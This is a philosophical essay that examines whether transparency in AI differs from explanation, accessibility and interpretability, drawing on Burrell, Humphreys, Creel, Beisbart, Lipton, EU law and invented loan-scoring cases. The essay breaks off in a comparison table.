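# Transparency in the philosophy of AI: is it distinct from explanation, accessibility and interpretability?

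## What do people ask for when they ask for transparent AI?

People call an AI system transparent when they can find out how it works, how its makers built it, or why it gave a particular result, and opaque when they can't. Governments, companies and professional bodies list transparency among the main requirements for acceptable AI. Philosophers disagree about what transparency is, partly because the word already had several uses when they began writing about it.

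### Trained models and the black box

Most of the systems in dispute contain a machine learning model. Such a model is a function that takes an input, such as the details on a loan application, and returns an output, such as an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. In ordinary software a programmer writes the whole rule, but here the programmer fixes only the general shape of the function, and a training procedure sets the numbers left open in it, called parameters. The procedure runs the function on past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, measures the error in the outputs, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats these steps many times.

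In the simplest models each item of the input has one parameter, its weight, and the output is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the applicant's details and the w's are the weights. With five items, a person can read the five weights and see, for example, that one missed payment lowers the total by as much as two years in the same job raises it. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers. It passes each sum through a simple non-linear function and feeds the results into the next layer. Without that function, the stack would reduce to a single weighted sum. The function lets the network fit far more intricate patterns, but it also means that a person can learn very little from an individual weight, because its effect on the output depends on a great many others. A large language model, which is a neural network that continues text, can have billions of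 weights.

Some people complain that AI is a "black box". In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses the phrase for a trained model that observers cannot comprehend, and he gives two reasons why. They may not know the model's internals or be able to access them, or they may have access but find the internals too complex to follow. Disclosing the internals solves only the first problem.

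The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew a finer division in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), which later writers on opacity often cite. People classified by an algorithm rarely have any concrete sense of how or why it got from the inputs to the result, and Burrell traces this to three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state withholds the workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between the way machine-learning models compute and the way humans reason. Burrell's example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining what makes an 8 an 8 would talk about loops and strokes, but the network's computation does not divide into steps of that kind, so even an expert who inspects all of it finds nothing that resembles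 a human reason.

The division matters in practice because each obstacle needs a different remedy. Publication addresses secrecy. Teaching people to read code, or having a trustworthy expert read it for them, addresses illiteracy. Neither does much about the mismatch, which needs a simpler model or a way to explain a complicated one. So a person who demands "transparency" without saying which obstacle they mean could be asking for any of these remedies.

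### One word, several requests

The documents that call for transparent AI seldom make clear what they are asking for. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 sets of principles or guidelines for ethical AI and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. A later review of 200 documents from 2014 to 2022, as described in Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, also found it among the most common. But Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing" as references to transparency. That grouping is their own and does not prove that the drafters used the words as synonyms. The drafters' proposals are better evidence of what they wanted, and these varied a great deal. Those who wanted more disclosure disagreed about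 whether it should cover the source code, the use of data, the system's limitations, the investments behind it, or only the fact that an organisation uses AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

A single text can contain several of these requests. In its commentary on *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, acknowledges that the term transparency "carries multiple meanings". The first is disclosing that AI is in use, and another is enabling people to understand how developers build, train and deploy a system. Transparency in the OECD's sense doesn't generally include disclosing source code, which the OECD thinks may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and may also be a trade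 secret. Some of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected do count disclosing source code as part of transparency.

European law also uses "transparency" in different senses. In the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems whose operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the systems professionally. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets different transparency obligations. As the European Commission summarises them, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. A chatbot's provider can meet the duty to inform with a one-line notice, even if nobody can interpret how the chatbot computes its replies.

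Before the Act, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had divided transparency into traceability (documentation of the data and algorithms), explainability, and communication (telling people that they are dealing with a machine), as Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020) set out in *Black box medicine and transparency*. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, complain that the group never defined transparency as a whole. They also point to a use of the word that AI policy mostly ignores. In the philosophy of technology, a tool is transparent when its user stops noticing it, as a practised blind walker feels the pavement rather than the handle of the cane. Andrada and colleagues call this seeing *through* a device, as opposed to seeing *into* it, which is what people want when they ask for a transparent credit score. A device can be transparent in one sense without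 the other, since an engineer may understand a broken device and a smoothly working one may be impenetrable.

People use the related terms "explainability" and "interpretability" no more consistently. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners who work with language technology. Seven said the two terms are interchangeable, and the others drew a clear line between them. Ten of the 15 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the AI Act, gives nearly the opposite definition, calling a system interpretable if a person can understand it correctly and assign meanings to its outputs. Fifteen interviews are a small sample, but Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, also finds the terminology inconsistent, with some researchers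 separating the two notions and others treating the difference as secondary.

These differences seem to reflect more than loose usage, since even careful writers who define their terms contradict each other. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), a survey of explainable AI in education, defines transparency as a model's intrinsic interpretability, a property of the model itself. Mittelstadt instead uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model functions or how it produced an output, and "transparency" for questions about the people, institutions and procedures around the model, such as who designed it, how they tested it and who governs it. A simple model from a secretive company would be transparent by the survey's definition but not by Mittelstadt's. He warns that his conventions may contradict other work, since the field has no broadly agreed definitions.

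### The question, and what depends on it

The question is what people mean when they call an AI system transparent. "Transparency" may mean the same as a related word, such as "disclosure", "explainability" or "interpretability", in which case one of the words is redundant. It may be a general term that covers several of these without being identical to any. Or it may refer to a distinct property, so that a system could have all the others without being transparent, or be transparent without having the others.

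Each of these answers has defenders. The survey of AI in education equates transparency with one neighbouring concept. The family view is probably the most common in policy writing. *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024), which covers one government-backed guideline from each of ten leading AI countries, treats transparency as an umbrella term that includes explainability. *Transparency of What?* divides transparency into four forms, according to whether it discloses the algorithm's use, its data, the model or the individual decision. Ordish and colleagues conclude that transparency is a distinct concept that need not include accessibility, communication or interpretability. Accessibility here means that particular people can obtain the information, and communication means that someone conveys it to them in a form they can follow.

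Someone who holds the family view still has to say what makes the members a family, and whether a system needs all of them or only some. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) describes interpretability and explainability as the two critical components of transparency. Its definition of transparency requires that people without a technical background can access and understand a system's internal mechanisms, but its definitions of the two components are satisfied if experts in the relevant domain can understand the outputs or the reasons for them. A system could therefore have both components in full and still not be transparent. The components apparently lack the requirement that lay people understand the system, and calling transparency a family does not explain where that requirement comes from.

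The disagreement over what "transparency" means affects people's arguments. They establish that transparency in one sense is valuable, burdensome or legally required, and then draw conclusions about transparency in another sense. So it isn't enough for everyone to say which sense they mean and move on.

A firm can use an objection to one demand for transparency to resist a different one. The OECD warns that requiring explainability may make some systems less accurate, because developers may have to reduce the variables to a number that people can understand, and that it may be a heavy burden on small firms. Hooper and Lunn quote an Israeli government policy that raises a similar concern about broad explainability requirements. These are objections to demanding explanations or simpler models. They don't apply to telling applicants that a machine scored them, which doesn't make the system less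 accurate, so they are not grounds for resisting "transparency" in general. A company can just as easily meet one demand and take credit for meeting another, for example by publishing a long technical file and announcing that its system is transparent when its customers still don't understand what happened to them.

One real dispute of this kind reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by EU data protection law. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The firm must describe the procedure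 and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. The judges added that it might be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have led to a different result. If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

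If transparency were simply disclosure, sending the customer the formula would have been the most transparent thing the firm could do. But the judges were interpreting a statute, not analysing a concept, and their wording can be read in more than one way. In the passage that *Why Algorithmic Transparency Matters* (2025) quotes, they ask for an explanation in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". If "transparent" already meant intelligible and accessible, "intelligible" and "easily accessible" would be redundant. This gives only weak support to those who keep the notions apart, since lawyers often use near-synonyms together.

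### Four cases

Real disputes like the Austrian one mix secrecy, complexity and poor communication together. Four invented systems separate them.

In Case A, a bank uses a points score to decide who gets a loan. It looks at five items: income, existing debts, years in the present job, missed payments in the last two years, and years at the current address. Each answer earns a fixed number of points, which the bank fitted to its records of past loans. Applicants whose total reaches a threshold get the loan. A clerk could score an application by hand in a minute or two. The bank keeps the items, the points and the threshold secret, and tells applicants only whether they got the loan.

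Case B is a language model with billions of parameters that its developer has published in full. Anyone can download the parameters, the code that trains and runs the model, the training data and the test records. Anyone with enough hardware can also run the model and look up any number in it. But the computation that leads from a question to an answer is far too long and tangled for anyone to follow, including the developer's own engineers.

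In case C, another bank uses a neural network to decide on loans and keeps the network entirely secret, but sends every rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation. This is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ, such as "You would have had the loan if your yearly income had been €4,000 higher." A separate program finds these statements by altering the application little by little until the network approves it, then reporting a small change that was enough. Suppose the statements are always true of the network. A rejected applicant then knows a change that would have reversed her own result, but not what else the network takes into account or how it treats other applicants.

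Case D uses the points score from case A, with the same five items, points and threshold. This time the bank has put the score on a public website, but only as source code, with no commentary. A programmer could quickly work out the whole scheme, but the applicants cannot read code, and nobody translates it for them.

Cases A and D contain the same model, so they can differ only in what the bank releases and who can use it. In Burrell's terms, the obstacle is secrecy in A and illiteracy in D, while the mismatch with human reasoning arises in B and C. The loan applicants in A, C and D are decision subjects, people about whom someone uses a system's output to decide something. The published language model in B has readers and users but no decision subjects as yet.

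## Can transparency be defined without mentioning access or communication?

The secret points score in case A and the published one in case D have the same items, points and threshold. They are equally transparent only under a definition that ignores what the bank releases and what its applicants can understand. Philosophers of science looked for a definition of this kind because computer simulations can baffle even the people who build and run them, so trade secrets and lay readers weren't their main concern.

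### Steps that nobody can check

A computer simulation calculates, step by step, how a system such as the atmosphere changes over time. As Beisbart recounts in *Opacity thought through* (2021), the philosopher Paul Humphreys called many simulations "epistemically opaque" in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), because people can't directly examine and check most of their steps.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) replaced this with a general definition. A process is epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X doesn't know some "epistemically relevant" element of it at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all such elements. What counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. Humphreys thinks simulations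 brought something new into science because, before the 1940s, scientists couldn't automate the route from a theory to its applications in a way that put parts of it completely out of human reach.

Neither definition mentions access or communication. But access and communication can still affect whether something is opaque in the weaker 2009 sense, because it doesn't matter *why* X lacks the knowledge. The applicant in case A doesn't know the points, so the scoring is opaque relative to her even though it is simple. If the bank sends her the scheme in plain words, the scoring is no longer opaque relative to her, even though it hasn't changed.

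Essential opacity is different, because nothing in human nature stops the applicant from learning how five items earn points. The score therefore isn't essentially opaque to her, whereas the language model in case B presumably is essentially opaque to everyone. So a definition independent of access has to concern what people *can* know about a system. "Can" here has to mean something like "could, given the system, its records and enough skill", since in another sense an outsider can't know a secret.

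The 2009 definition is also all-or-nothing. It counts a simulation as opaque whether it has one obscure routine or a million. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and Humphreys himself says that readers can easily construct definitions of partial and full opacity.

### Patched climate models

In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) found a different source of opacity in the way scientists build climate models. These models combine equations from physics with many sub-models. Some processes, such as those inside clouds, are too small for the model to represent explicitly, so modellers add a simplified stand-in for their overall effect (O'Loughlin 2023, *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*). Modellers add more parts over time, and when a new part doesn't work with the old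 ones, they patch the code. Such a patch, called a kludge, has no justification in climate theory and stays because the model doesn't work without it.

Suppose that the cloud part of a climate model makes the planet 0.3 degrees too warm, and a patch elsewhere happens to cool it by 0.3 degrees. The model matches the temperature records even though both parts are faulty. If someone then corrects only the cloud part, the model fits the records less well. Lenhard and Winsberg call the general problem confirmation holism, meaning that evidence supports or undermines the model as a whole and can't be divided among its parts. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2020) quotes a passage in which they say that scientists understand a model when they can identify how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. They argue that this is extremely difficult or even impossible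 for complex climate models.

Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that patching, stand-ins for small processes and tuning of the model's settings are all to some extent inevitable in complex models. All three make it harder to treat the model as a set of separate parts. *Fixing high ECS models*, a conference abstract, describes a recent case involving equilibrium climate sensitivity (the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide). Several models used for the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produced values outside the range that earlier models had led scientists to expect, and it was difficult to find out why.

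But "impossible" seems too strong as a general claim. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), who compare climate models with AI models, hold that climate models earned trust partly because scientists can sometimes trace a success or failure to a particular sub-model. If so, holism is more of an obstacle in some cases than in others.

The climate scientists in this example can all read code, and no one is hiding anything from them, but their model is still opaque to them. Defining opacity as secrecy or as a failure to communicate would therefore not cover their case.

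### Which algorithm, which code, which run

Humphreys concluded in 2004 that where opacity can't be removed, scientists have to stop insisting on transparency and judge a model by trial and error. Creel thinks he gives up on it too early. One of her examples comes from the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second and discards the rest. Physicists there were considering neural networks for this, and some called the prospect "a nightmare" because they wanted to be able to check how the software chose. Creel argues that even if they can't know everything about such a system, they may be able to know the part they need. She divides that knowledge into three forms.

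A system has *functional transparency* when it is possible to know its algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output. Kludges can obscure these rules, because a climate model can appear to follow a simple algorithm while its patches change what it computes. A trained model involves two algorithms, the training procedure and the rule that the procedure produces, and Creel applies the term to both. Engineers usually know the training procedure but may be unable to state the learned rule, even when they have every parameter.

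*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing how a particular program works. Being able to read the code isn't enough either, because one has to understand how its parts together produce the result. Creel describes two standard software packages in cosmology, CLASS and CAMB. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with both, compared the results and found previously unknown coding errors.

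*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a computer on a balloon-borne telescope. The algorithm and the code may be faultless, so nobody will find the error by studying them. Creel also counts certain faults in data as problems of run transparency. Some of the scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend count earlier arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, these scores inherit the bias, and someone who reads only the algorithm or the code won't see it.

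The third category, run transparency, is rather wide. It covers both a flipped bit, which affects one run, and skewed arrest records, which affect every run that uses them. Creel also includes a technique that Google researchers used to investigate an image-recognising network. They started from random noise and repeatedly altered it towards an image the network would label a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained arms, apparently because the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed something about the training data. But the researchers also learned something about the rule the network applies, which sounds like functional transparency. In a trained model the data determine the rule, so the line between the two forms is harder to draw than in a hand-written program.

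### A points score in two programs

The points score from cases A and D is simple enough to show the three forms separately. Suppose that an applicant gets 1 point for every €1,000 of yearly income, loses 1 for every €1,000 of debt, gets 2 for each year in her job, loses 10 for each missed payment, and gets 1 for each year at her address. The bank lends to anyone with at least 30 points. An applicant with an income of €32,000, debts of €6,000, four years in her job, one missed payment and seven years at her address scores

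32 − 6 + 8 − 10 + 7 = 31

and should get the loan.

The bank has two programs for this. The first has one line for each item and a last line that compares the total with 30. A contractor wrote the second in an old language. It has a separate routine for each item, stores the points in hundredths, and keeps the running total in memory that other routines also use. Both programs add the same points and apply the same threshold, so they implement the same algorithm in different code.

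Suppose the second program processes this applicant's file. The number of missed payments is 1, which the computer stores as 0001. A memory fault flips one bit, making it 0011, which is 3. The program subtracts 30 points instead of 10, arrives at 11, and refuses the loan.

Three employees look into it. The loan manager has the points scheme on paper, works out a total of 31 by hand and sees that something is wrong. She can't tell whether the 20-point difference came from two extra missed payments, €20,000 of extra debt or a mistake in the code. A programmer who knows the first program thoroughly can explain how it produces a total, but has no record of the morning's run. A technician can see from the log that the application form listed 1 missed payment, the memory held 3, the machine reported a fault and the total was 11. He doesn't know how many points an applicant loses for a missed payment.

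| Employee | Algorithm (functional) | Code (structural) | This run (run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan manager | yes | no | no |
| Programmer of the first program | yes | yes | no |
| Technician with the log | no | no | yes |

Creel claims that each form can occur without either of the others. The example supports this for functional and run transparency, but structural transparency without functional transparency is more doubtful. It's hard to see how anyone could know how a program carries out an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is. Creel's evidence comes from neural networks. Someone with the weights and an input image could trace the response of every unit in a small network and still not know what rule the network uses to tell one kind of image from another.

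That person certainly knows the parts of the program and what passes between them. If that is enough for structural transparency, then someone can have structural transparency without functional transparency, as Creel says. But Creel introduces structural transparency as understanding how the parts bring about the algorithm, and anyone who understands that seems to have functional transparency too. Creel's argument against Humphreys does not depend on this point. Humphreys expected step-by-step knowledge to yield the algorithm as well, and Creel only needs to claim that tracing the steps may not reveal the rule.

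The table records what three employees know, which isn't quite the same as how transparent the program is. They could have learned the rest, the manager by asking for the log and the technician by asking for the points sheet. But suppose the bank's computer keeps no logs. Then the flipped bit leaves no trace once the memory has been overwritten, and no amount of access or teaching will reveal it. The run is opaque to everyone because of how the bank set up the system.

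### Speed and size

According to Humphreys, the computations in a typical simulation are "so fast and so complex" that people can't in practice repeat or follow them, even working together. Creel objects to the point about speed. A modern computer does even the simplest sum too fast for anyone to watch, but a person can examine the code and the log as soon as it has finished. No one in the debate thinks that transparency requires following a computation as it happens.

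In 2004 Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a human could examine each step. Creel answers that slowing it down only shows that the real difficulty is the number of steps. Suppose the model in case B has ten billion parameters and uses each of them in one multiplication to produce one word. Someone who checked one multiplication per second, without sleeping, would need more than three hundred years to check that word, however slowly the machine had run.

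Even a checker who lived long enough to follow every step might not understand their combined effect. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton tried to solve the time problem by requiring that a person be able to step through a model's calculations "in reasonable time". Creel replies that tracing one prediction still doesn't give a person knowledge of the model, since the only path they can trace might be the one that immediately produces an error message. No one can trace every path when the possible inputs are infinite, so a person needs to know how the model's parts relate.

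Beisbart reaches a similar conclusion from a weakness in Humphreys's definition, which leaves open how large the "epistemically relevant elements" are. If an element is a large unit, such as the state of the simulated climate on a given day, there may be few enough for a scientist to know, and then the simulation isn't opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it's doubtful that each one is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a clearer test. As Beisbart summarises it, a simulation is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. This avoids the dilemma because the whole process is too long to check, however it is divided.

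Beisbart thinks that even this leaves something out. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She knows that a variable stood above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not grasp that the first fact is part of the reason for the second. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. In that case, the simulation isn't fully transparent to her, because she doesn't understand how its steps are connected.

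Schliesser (2026) still includes speed in the definition of opacity. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* defines "Humphreys opacity" as the inability of a decision-maker or responsible agent to survey the steps from input to output in a timely manner. By this standard, he says, large language models are opaque to both users and engineers, and it isn't obvious that either could survey the steps even afterwards. Timeliness concerns whether knowledge arrives soon enough to be useful, which matters to someone who has to act on an output within the hour. But Schliesser also compares language models with aircraft, whose flight recorders help investigators reconstruct a crash, and complains that the models have no equivalent. Since a flight recorder is useful after the event, the knowledge he finds lacking here is the kind Creel has in mind.

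### Transparency for the sake of explanation

Creel gives two reasons why people are right to want transparency. First, it helps them explain things. On one leading view, scientists explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts of the mechanism behind it and the causal relations among them. They can't do this if they can see only a system's inputs and outputs. Second, transparency helps people detect artifacts, by which she means results or behaviour that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted.

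The first reason does not show that transparency is the ability to explain, because a person can need one thing to get another without the two being the same. The loan manager can know the whole points scheme before anyone has applied for a loan, when there is no decision yet to explain. She can also use that knowledge for other purposes, such as predicting how many applicants the bank will refuse next year. In her dissertation, *Opening the Black Box* (2021), Creel argues that each of three ways of gaining knowledge about an opaque system serves a different explanatory purpose. This suggests that transparency is a body of knowledge that people can use to give different explanations.

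Creel, however, credits LIME, a program that produces post-hoc explanations, with a limited functional transparency. LIME takes one output of a complicated model, such as a diagnosis of flu, and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour on similar cases. A doctor then sees a short list of the factors that counted most, perhaps sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. For Creel, this provides faithful information about how the model behaves on cases like this patient's, even though the model never calculates that sum, but not about its code or the particular run. A full trace of the computation would give the doctor more information about the system but a worse explanation of the diagnosis.

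So Creel allows that an explanation can make a system more transparent. Transparency and explanation can still be distinct if the explanation does this by giving someone knowledge of the system, as she describes. A soothing but false list of symptoms might satisfy the doctor just as well, but it wouldn't add any transparency by Creel's definition.

### How well Humphreys's notion fits machine learning

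Humphreys had simulations in mind, which at least start from equations that somebody chose. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* still applies his 2009 definition to trained models, because nobody can monitor the adjustment of so many weights, and inspecting the finished model doesn't easily reveal which patterns it relies on.

Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, collects statements about opacity from working scientists and other commentators. He finds that they describe difficulties in achieving particular things, such as predicting a model's outputs accurately, and asks whether Humphreys's kind of opacity causes these difficulties. He concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning and is one partial cause among others. Another cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

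This second cause fits badly with the idea of too many steps. A climate scientist can ignore billions of additions and talk about ocean temperature, because the programmers built the simulation around such quantities. Nobody designed the parameters of a language model to stand for anything, so a researcher who wants to ignore the multiplications has to find a higher-level description. If researchers found a good one, people would understand the model better even though it had the same number of parameters. Definitions based on what people can know favour saying that the model had been transparent all along, which sounds a little odd, while definitions based on what they do know favour saying that the discovery made it transparent.

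Beisbart sees two ways to clarify the word "opacity". It can cover all the difficulties that people have with machine learning models, or it can name the one specific problem that does most to explain them. The broad use matches how scientists talk, but calling a model opaque then conveys very little, since the model might be easy to predict and hard to understand, or the reverse. The narrow use is more informative if one problem stands out, which is uncertain because there are several partial causes. Boge, in the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie* 2025, claims that AI also has its own dimension of opacity, beyond what Creel and Beisbart described in simulations.

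A narrow definition can also fail in practice, because readers still take the word in its ordinary sense. Beisbart had already noticed this in the literature on simulations. Cyrille Imbert used "opacity" for a difficulty that arises when experts from several fields build a simulation together and none of them can understand all of it. This difficulty has little to do with the number of steps.

### The case for leaving access and communication out

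Creel sets aside both access and communication at the start of her analysis. She says opacity can occur when a company or government conceals information, or when people receive information they can't understand. She considers only the opacity "that vexes skilled and knowledgeable creators and users of computational systems", because it is endemic to complex computation. In machine-learning systems, she traces it to the mismatch Burrell described between machine learning and human reasoning.

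That is a reason to study the third problem separately, but it doesn't show that the first two have nothing to do with transparency, and Creel doesn't claim it does. She calls all three problems opacities. People who want to keep access and communication out of the definition, as Ordish and colleagues do, can borrow her three forms of transparency but need their own argument for the exclusion.

If the owners of a climate model or neural network published everything about it and every citizen learned to program, the system would still be obscure, so access and communication together aren't sufficient for transparency. They don't seem necessary either. Suppose a researcher writes a ten-line program for her own use, understands all of it and shows it to nobody. It would be strange to call her program opaque, and stranger still to say that it becomes more transparent each time she emails an unchanged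 copy to a colleague.

An opponent can accept the story but draw a different conclusion. Some of a thing's properties can change when nothing happens to it. A singer becomes famous because other people hear of her, and perhaps a program becomes transparent because other people can see into it. So the argument works only for someone who already thinks transparency is more like fragility, which a vase has whether or not anyone drops it.

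Beisbart gives some support to the comparison with fragility. He rejects Humphreys's view that opacity is lack of knowledge, because a person may not know something simply because they never looked, whereas opacity requires a barrier to knowing. He therefore defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He doesn't tie this difficulty to particular people, because philosophers who call simulations opaque are interested in how simulations relate to people generally. He suggests judging it by a human or scientist of average ability.

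If a bank keeps its points scheme secret, outsiders will find it very difficult to know why they were refused. Beisbart's definition avoids counting this as opacity only if the difficulty has to come from the method itself. He seems to intend this restriction, since all the difficulties he discusses arise from the simulation's own computations and their complexity. With that restriction, the score in case A is as transparent as the score in case D, and the model in case B is opaque even though it has been published. Critics object that "knowable" always means knowable by someone. This is true of a standard based on average human ability, but that standard is the same for every system, so it doesn't change when the bank changes its disclosure policy.

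Distinguishing a system's workings from what its owner does with the information also has a practical use, just as Creel offers her three forms of transparency as a tool for working out which kind of opacity to remove. An inspector who hears that a credit score "lacks transparency" doesn't yet know whether to order the bank to publish its scheme or to build a different model. She would know if one word referred to the workings and other words to the bank's conduct, but she would know just as well if everyone spoke of "transparency of workings" and "transparency of the bank". The practical argument is therefore a good reason to draw the distinction, but a much weaker reason to reserve the bare word "transparency" for one side of it.

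## Is an interpretable model the same thing as a transparent one?

An inspector who finds a bank's credit model too obscure may order the bank to replace it with an interpretable one, meaning a model whose workings a person can follow. On a system-centred account, a model is transparent if people can know how it works. Following a model is the obvious way to get that knowledge, but interpretability and transparency are different properties if people can know how a model works without being able to follow it, or if they can follow every step and still not know something important.

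### Lipton's three levels

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine-learning researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He found that people used the word to mean two different things. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works. The other is post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about an output afterwards, often without showing how the model works. Lipton describes transparency at three levels.

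A model has *simulatability* if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton's test for this, which Creel criticised, is whether a person can step through a calculation in reasonable time. But a person can do that without grasping the whole model, as a decision tree shows. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. If every applicant answers 20 questions and every sequence of answers leads to a different endpoint, the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 endpoints. A clerk could take one applicant through it in a few minutes but would need months to read all of it.

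*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a medical decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This rules out some very short models. If one of the five items in a points score were "factor 7", a number bought from another company that won't say how it is calculated, the clerk could still add up the score but wouldn't know what that item measured.

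Lipton's third level, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. Training provably reaches a unique solution for a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem.

A model's weights may mislead even when anyone can read them. Lipton points out that vaccination can have a positive or a negative weight in a model of flu risk, depending on which other inputs the model includes. Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 old and 1,000 young patients. It vaccinated 800 of the old and 200 of the young, and the vaccine halved everyone's risk, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. Then 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated patients caught flu (80 old, 4 young), against 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated (40 old, 32 young). A linear model without age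 as an input gives vaccination a weight of +1.2 percentage points. Adding age changes the weight to −6 points. Both weights summarize the records correctly, but a reader who understands the first model could still wrongly conclude from it that vaccines cause flu.

### Five inputs and ten thousand

Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks aren't.

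Suppose a bank replaces its five-item score with a weighted sum of 10,000 items, covering every purchase category, every bill and every month of an applicant's history. At ten seconds per item, a clerk needs less than a minute to score an application by the old method and almost 28 hours by the new one, so the new model isn't simulatable by any ordinary standard.

Still, anyone with the table of weights can learn a lot about the model. Raising item *i* by one unit changes the score by exactly its weight, wᵢ, whatever the values of the other 9,999 items. So the clerk can tell an applicant exactly how much a missed payment counts against him. She can also sort the table to find the heaviest items and check whether age or postcode has any weight. But she can't take in the reasons for a refusal as a whole. If 5,100 items counted slightly against an applicant and 4,900 slightly for him, the complete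 reason is 10,000 lines long, and any short version leaves most of it out.

This model is hard to follow, but its workings are easy to look up. Whether it's transparent on a system-centred account therefore depends on what "know" means. If knowing how a model works means having it all in mind, the model is opaque to everybody. If it means being able to find out any fact about the workings, the model is quite transparent, just as a railway timetable is clear even though nobody has memorised it. The second reading seems closer to what an inspector needs to check for a forbidden item. The first is closer to what Beisbart wants, which is an understanding of how the steps connect.

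The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to follow. A score with 10,000 yes-or-no items, each worth one point, has as many weights as the irregular model, but it can be described completely as the number of yes answers. The irregular model is hard to follow because it has no such short description.

### Transparency of the method, interpretability of the model

Lipton treats transparency as a kind of interpretability. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, instead treat it as a separate and more basic notion. On their account, transparency concerns the machine-learning method, interpretability concerns the model together with data, and explainability adds human involvement.

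They call a method transparent if its designer can describe and motivate the processes that extract parameters from training data and produce outputs for new data. They divide transparency into three kinds. A neural network has *model transparency* because people can write down its structure and input-output relation mathematically. It often lacks *design transparency* because engineers tend to choose the number and size of its layers by rule of thumb. It has only partial *algorithmic transparency* because, although people can write down the training procedure, settings such as the size of each adjustment are usually guesses, and a second training run may well produce different parameters.

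Roscher and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean presenting some properties of a model in terms that a person can understand. A simple stand-in for the model can do this, so they count LIME's weighted sums as interpretations, whereas Lipton would call them post-hoc explanations. Explainability requires more than interpretability, because a set of interpretations explains a result only when combined with knowledge of the subject and a question to answer. For example, "Why did the model make this decision?" requires a different explanation from "Why did it treat these two similar cases differently?"

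Roscher and colleagues say their view of transparency is closely related to Lipton's, and they quote his definition. But the same models fall into different categories under the two schemes.

| | Five-item score | 10,000 irregular weights | Published language model (case B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable (Lipton) | yes | no | no |
| Decomposable (Lipton) | yes | if every item has a plain meaning | no |
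| Model-transparent (Roscher and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |

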